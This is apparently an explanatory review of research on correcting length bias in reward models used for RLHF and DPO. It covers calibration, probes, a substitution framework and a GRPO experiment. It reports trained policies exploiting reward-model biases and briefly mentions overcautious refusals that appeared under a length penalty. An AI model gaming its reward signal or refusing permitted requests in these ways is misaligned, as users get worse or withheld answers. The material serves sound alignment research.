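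Taken at face value, human labels conflict with these assumptions. The chosen response was longer in 66 percent of ODIN's test pairs and 58 percent of FiMi-RM's. A developer who forces the correlation to zero is therefore assuming that about all of that imbalance comes from people overrating length. Huang and colleagues allow for some doubt by including a constant that adjusts the strength of the correction.

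The probe assumes that making a correct solution wordier shouldn't change how it ranks against an incorrect one, and that a single direction represents wordiness. It doesn't require length and quality to be unrelated in general. The first assumption is easy to defend in grade-school math. But the wordy versions were generated with a prompt for more explanation and context as well as more length, so the direction may partly represent explanation. On open-ended questions, removing it could also remove credit for explanation that readers want.

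### A pooled correlation of zero

ODIN, FiMi-RM and calibration all estimate how scores depend on length by pooling responses to many prompts. Two hypothetical reward models illustrate what can go wrong. Each scores two answers to prompt A and two to prompt B.

| Prompt | Words | First model | Second model | Second model, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
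| B | 300 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The first model scores the longer answer one point higher on both prompts, so its within-prompt correlation is 1. Its pooled correlation is 0 because its scores average half a point lower on prompt B, which has longer answers, than on prompt A, and this drop between the prompts cancels the rises within them. A calibration line through the four points is flat, so calibration changes nothing, and best-of-2 selection still picks the longer answer every time.

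The second model's scores don't depend on length within a prompt. They are higher on prompt B, which produces a pooled correlation of 0.89 between length and score. The best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words, and subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to 0. But the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points lower than the shorter one, so calibration has created a preference for shorter answers that the reward model didn't have.

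### The re-test with 64 responses per prompt

Lamparth and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice, using the five reward models in the probe table. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted calibration and the probe on one set of prompts and tested them on a separate set of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K math problems. For AlpacaEval, they built a new probe from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt.

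On AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlations on the same responses are very different.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, calibrated | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, calibrated | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
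| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |
| Average absolute value | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

Before any correction, the average within-prompt correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval was only about a third of the pooled correlation. The AllenAI model slightly favored shorter answers to the same prompt, although its pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 was 0.369. Much of the newer models' correlation on RewardBench 2 may therefore come from differences between prompts, though the two tests use different texts and different kinds of correlation.

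Calibration helped DeBERTa, which strongly preferred longer responses, but it harmed the four newer models on GSM8K. Their within-prompt correlation between score and length was almost zero before calibration, averaging 0.02 in absolute value, and rose to 0.12 afterward.

The invented models suggest why the signs differ. If the AlpacaEval prompts that get longer answers also get higher-scoring ones, the pooled curve is too steep, and subtracting it penalizes the longer answers to each prompt. On GSM8K, a small language model may write longer solutions to harder problems and get more of them wrong. The pooled curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would give longer solutions a bonus. The re-test didn't measure these differences between prompts, so this explanation is a conjecture.

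The probe brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in nine of the ten cases. The exception, Skywork Qwen 8B on GSM8K, was already at −0.005. The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because its AlpacaEval version comes from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the calibration curve mixes prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve would make the test fairer to calibration. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the probe and the re-test.

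Best-of-64 selection gave less clear-cut results. On AlpacaEval, the researchers compared each corrected model's selections with those of the uncorrected model, using a win rate adjusted for length. With the probe, four of the five models had win rates of 51.5 to 54.4 percent, but the AllenAI model's was 46.2 percent. With calibration, two models did significantly better than 50 percent and two did significantly worse.

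On GSM8K, average accuracy was 62.1 percent without correction, 62.8 with the probe and 61.2 with calibration. Nearly all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa, the weakest model, and the other four changed by no more than 0.2 points. Calibration hurt the AllenAI model most, lowering its accuracy by 3.6 points. Reducing a within-prompt correlation that is already small therefore doesn't reliably improve the choice of answers.

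### What a claim of no length bias needs

Showing that a reward model has no remaining length bias requires measuring the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N selection compares only such answers, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that PPO training also works within prompts. A correlation pooled across prompts can be zero when the bias remains or large when it is gone. Singhal and colleagues found a within-prompt correlation of 0.62 on RLCD after length balancing, so differences between prompts don't explain it.

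Evaluations also need separate figures for different kinds of prompt. After calibration, Skywork Qwen 8B had a within-prompt correlation of −0.138 on AlpacaEval and 0.134 on GSM8K. Their equally weighted average is −0.002, even though the model favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer answers on GSM8K.

Even if the within-prompt correlation between length and score is zero on every kind of prompt, a penalty on words could be canceling out a bonus for list items. A positive correlation could come from answers that are longer because they are better. Detecting the penalty and the bonus requires rewrites that change length and content separately, as described earlier.

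## What happens when a policy is trained against the corrected reward model

Developers test a corrected reward model on existing responses, but a policy in training writes new ones. In those new responses, length may correlate more strongly with detail, list items or confidence than it did in the test. A reward model with no net preference for length on its training pairs can then favor longer answers, as the worked example showed. Training the policy can also change these correlations, because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

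### How training changes the mix of responses

RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is the strength of that penalty and π₀ is the starting policy, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. When β is 0.3 and one response scores 0.9 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 20-fold.

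The fully fitted reward model in the worked example adds 0.90 for having more list items and subtracts 0.20 for being longer. The table applies the formula to two invented starting policies that both write long answers half the time.

| Response | Policy A, before | Policy A, after | Policy B, before | Policy B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, few items | 40% | 6.1% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Short, many items | 10% | 30.5% | 25% | 62.9% |
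| Long, few items | 10% | 0.8% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Long, many items | 40% | 62.6% | 25% | 32.3% |
| All long responses | 50% | 63.4% | 50% | 33.9% |

Policy A's answers get longer even though the reward model penalizes length, because the reward model also favors answers with many items, and most of policy A's answers with many items are long. In policy B's answers, length and item count are unrelated, so the length penalty has its full effect and the answers get shorter. The reward model is the same in both cases, so testing it can't show whether answers will get longer or shorter unless we also know what the starting policy tends to write.

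The scale of the scores also affects how much the policy changes. Halving every score leaves the rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. If a length-balanced reward model separates responses by smaller margins than the ordinary one, a policy trained with the same β will change less in every respect, including length. This could explain some of the reduced growth in answer length on RLCD.

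### Evidence from direct preference optimization

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found an early sign of such a shift. DPO uses no separate reward model, but a policy trained with it defines an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

This reward is high for responses that training made more likely. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries ranked by people. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than the others (79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 versus 35.2 in the summaries), but the trained policies' answers were about twice as long on average.

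The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the datasets. But when β was 0.1, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance in the reward on responses the policy wrote itself, a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68.

The researchers also tried a length penalty, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)),

where |y| is the number of tokens and α sets the penalty's strength. When the chosen response is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. It learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. Even so, Lamparth and colleagues report that length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variance on the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 penalized settings.

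Park and colleagues conclude that DPO policies exploit length outside the range of their training data. The correlation between length and implicit reward could also have a simpler cause. The implicit reward adds one term per token, and when the policy wrote the text itself, the expected value of each term is never negative, so longer answers tend to have higher rewards. This would happen even if training had changed only the policy's choice of words and not the length of its answers. It might explain why the correlation persisted despite the penalty, but it doesn't explain why the unpenalized answers doubled in length.

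*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes the problem to DPO itself, arguing that its optimization is sensitive to length. A modified loss made answers 10 to 40 percent shorter while improving performance. These DPO results may not apply to an ordinary reward model, which scores the whole response at once. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, which can distort them in the ways described earlier.

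The penalty's effect on quality was mixed. In one comparison on the dialogue data, the penalized policy ended training with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. On TL;DR with β at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56 percent to about 45 percent. Park and colleagues describe the TL;DR decreases as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this one was significant. The drop is about 2.5 standard errors with 256 answers per policy, though each policy comes from a single training run.

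*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) includes the same penalty as a baseline. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty shortened Llama 2 70B's answers without improving their length-adjusted win rate.

### Reward bias substitution

Removing the reward for one undesirable feature can lead a policy to rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and define it by comparing two trained policies:

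1. List the features of interest, and mark the spurious ones, which don't themselves affect a response's true quality.
2. On a fixed collection of responses, find the linear combination of features that best predicts the reward model's score. The coefficient on length measures the score's reliance on length.
3. Correct the score so that this coefficient shrinks, for example by subtracting the coefficient times the length.
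4. From the same starting policy, train one policy against the original score and another against the corrected score.
5. Compare the two policies' responses by their average true quality and by the average of every spurious feature other than length.

The comparison has six possible results.

| Average true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
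| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effective change | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction counts as a contaminated success whether the other feature increases or decreases. It would count even if it made a policy flatter its users less, although most people would consider that a bonus. The word "substitution" fits best when the other feature increases.

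### Why a fixed test set can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of responses can always distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the collection.

The proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone. The original reward is length + confidence + accuracy, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence + accuracy. In the test collection, the three numbers are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The corrected reward is therefore uncorrelated with length in that collection, and the correction looks perfect.

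The starting policy's responses also follow a Gaussian distribution with the same means and variances, but their features can be correlated. If the correlations form a matrix Σ and the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights c, training moves the average features from zero to Σc/β. The original weights are (1, 1, 1) and the corrected ones are (0, 1, 1). Subtracting one result from the other shows that the correction changes the average of each feature by

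−(correlation of length with that feature) / β.

The table gives four starting policies with β set to 1. In all four, the correction lowers average length by 1.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
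| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the published proof, the middle two policies have a length–confidence correlation of +0.5, so the second spurious feature falls. The table reverses the sign, which doesn't affect the argument but makes that feature rise, as it would in an ordinary substitution.

All four rows use the same reward models and the same test responses, with the same true quality, so the test scores are the same in every row. Only the starting policy differs, and the test doesn't use it. Adding more test responses of the same kind, or measuring more of their features, wouldn't make the scores differ between rows.

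If the test responses come from the starting policy, however, a developer who knows β can estimate what training will do by weighting each response by exp(r/β), as in the table for policies A and B. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

Even under the theorem, a fixed test can be a useful predictor, though not a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of error and optimized a policy against each. The reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO.

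A second theorem shows that measuring the average true quality and the average of each spurious feature on both trained policies' responses is enough to determine the outcome. This follows almost directly because the outcomes are defined by those averages. The averages are hard to obtain because a developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. Without both, the developer can conclude at most that none of the measured features changed.

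### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against Skywork Llama 8B, one of the five reward models in their best-of-N re-test. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

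r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times for 600 steps.

After training, the policy was tested for accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on TriviaQA, where it must write its own answer to a factual question. On TriviaQA, the policy also gave the probability that its answer was correct. The last row of the table shows how well these probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

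| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Separation of correct from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest penalty (λ = 8), the policy gave shorter responses and was wrong more often on TriviaQA, yet it expressed slightly more confidence. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at this penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

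Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. In their account, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models already tend to penalize hedging. If so, length and confidence would be negatively correlated in the starting policy's responses, as in the third row of the Gaussian table.

The measurements support only part of this account. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Sounding more certain doesn't by itself lower a policy's accuracy, so something else may have changed as well. The researchers didn't measure refusals or test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the trained policy's more confident answers.

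The policy could also have moved toward features that nobody tracked. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited the same reward model and found that, besides invented details, it favored triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. They didn't test expressed confidence. Lamparth and colleagues measured one other feature, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and found no significant change.

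The strongest penalty also overcorrected for length. Without any penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average response, so there was little growth to correct. At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowers a response's score by 4 points, so if two responses that differ by 50 tokens had equal scores before the penalty, the Bradley–Terry model would give the shorter one a 98 percent chance of being preferred. The milder penalty brought responses back to about their original length, and its drop in TriviaQA accuracy was within measurement uncertainty. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed responses well below their original length.

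A similar length penalty had a different side effect in another experiment. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained three other language models with PPO, win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. They gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### From a length penalty to length balancing

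The GRPO experiment used one policy, one reward model and a penalty subtracted from the score, but no length-balanced preference data. Balancing would cause the same kind of harm only if three conditions held.

First, balancing would have to reduce the reward for length on the policy's own responses. It apparently did so on Stack and WebGPT, where the balanced policies wrote shorter answers than their starting models, by 27 percent on Stack and 37 percent in the WebGPT replication. The strongest GRPO penalty shortened answers by 11 percent, so balancing can shorten them enough to raise the same concern. This condition may not hold on RLCD, where the preference for length largely survived.

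Second, the balanced reward model would still have to favor some other undesirable feature, such as unwarranted confidence. This is likely if the original labels favored that feature, because balancing for length leaves that preference in the data.

Third, that feature would have to be more common in the starting policy's shorter responses than in its longer ones, so that rewarding length less makes it more common. Confidence may meet this condition if hedging makes answers longer. Item count probably doesn't, since answers with more items tend to be longer, so a weaker reward for length would tend to reduce the number of items.

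The impossibility proof assumes a correction applied to an existing reward, so it doesn't formally cover edits to training data. Lamparth and colleagues say only that they expect the conclusion to extend to data edits in DPO. Extending the proof to data edits for a separate reward model takes little further argument, because the proof depends on the scores before and after the correction, not on how the developer changed them. It would apply to any balanced dataset that changed the scores in the same way. Real balancing may also change other parts of the score, especially if it leaves too little data.

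Neither Singhal and colleagues nor Bu and colleagues measured the confidence or factual accuracy of their balanced policies. Running the TriviaQA test on policies trained against an ordinary reward model and a balanced one would show whether balancing has the same side effect as the penalty.

### What 30 studies left unmeasured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and looked for the evidence that their second theorem requires. None of the works reported all of it.

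| Evidence about the trained or selected responses | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved, but other spurious features not fully measured | 12 |
| Effect of the correction on quality not isolated or not measured | 13 |

The first group includes the length-balancing experiments of Singhal and colleagues and of Bu and colleagues, and the DPO penalty of Park and colleagues. The group's other two methods are score calibration and the linear probe, which the survey includes because of the best-of-N re-test, not their original results.

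Most of the 12 works with improved quality tracked no other feature. A few reported answer length, and one also reported the policy's refusal rate on harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None of the 30 works measured confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment, in the trained policy's responses.

These counts don't mean that all 30 corrections failed. The standard is demanding, partly because any detectable change in another spurious feature rules out a clean success. By default, Lamparth and colleagues count any change that exceeds the statistical noise. A larger study has less noise, so a correction that counted as a clean success in a smaller study could count as contaminated because of a change too small to matter. Their alternative threshold, based on the size of the change, avoids this problem.

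Some of the reported failures are uncertain too. The balanced policy of Bu and colleagues is counted as a failure, but GPT-4o may have preferred the unbalanced policy's answers just because they were longer. Adjusting win rates for length only partly corrects for this bias. In a result the survey cites from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a model's length-adjusted win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the length requested in the prompt changed.

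Lamparth and colleagues recommend that future studies use the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

When quality falls, they also recommend repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version beats no correction at all, the full correction was too strong. If every version lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful. Researchers could test length balancing this way by discarding only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the surplus pairs in which the longer response won, then training a reward model on each version of the data and a policy against each reward model.
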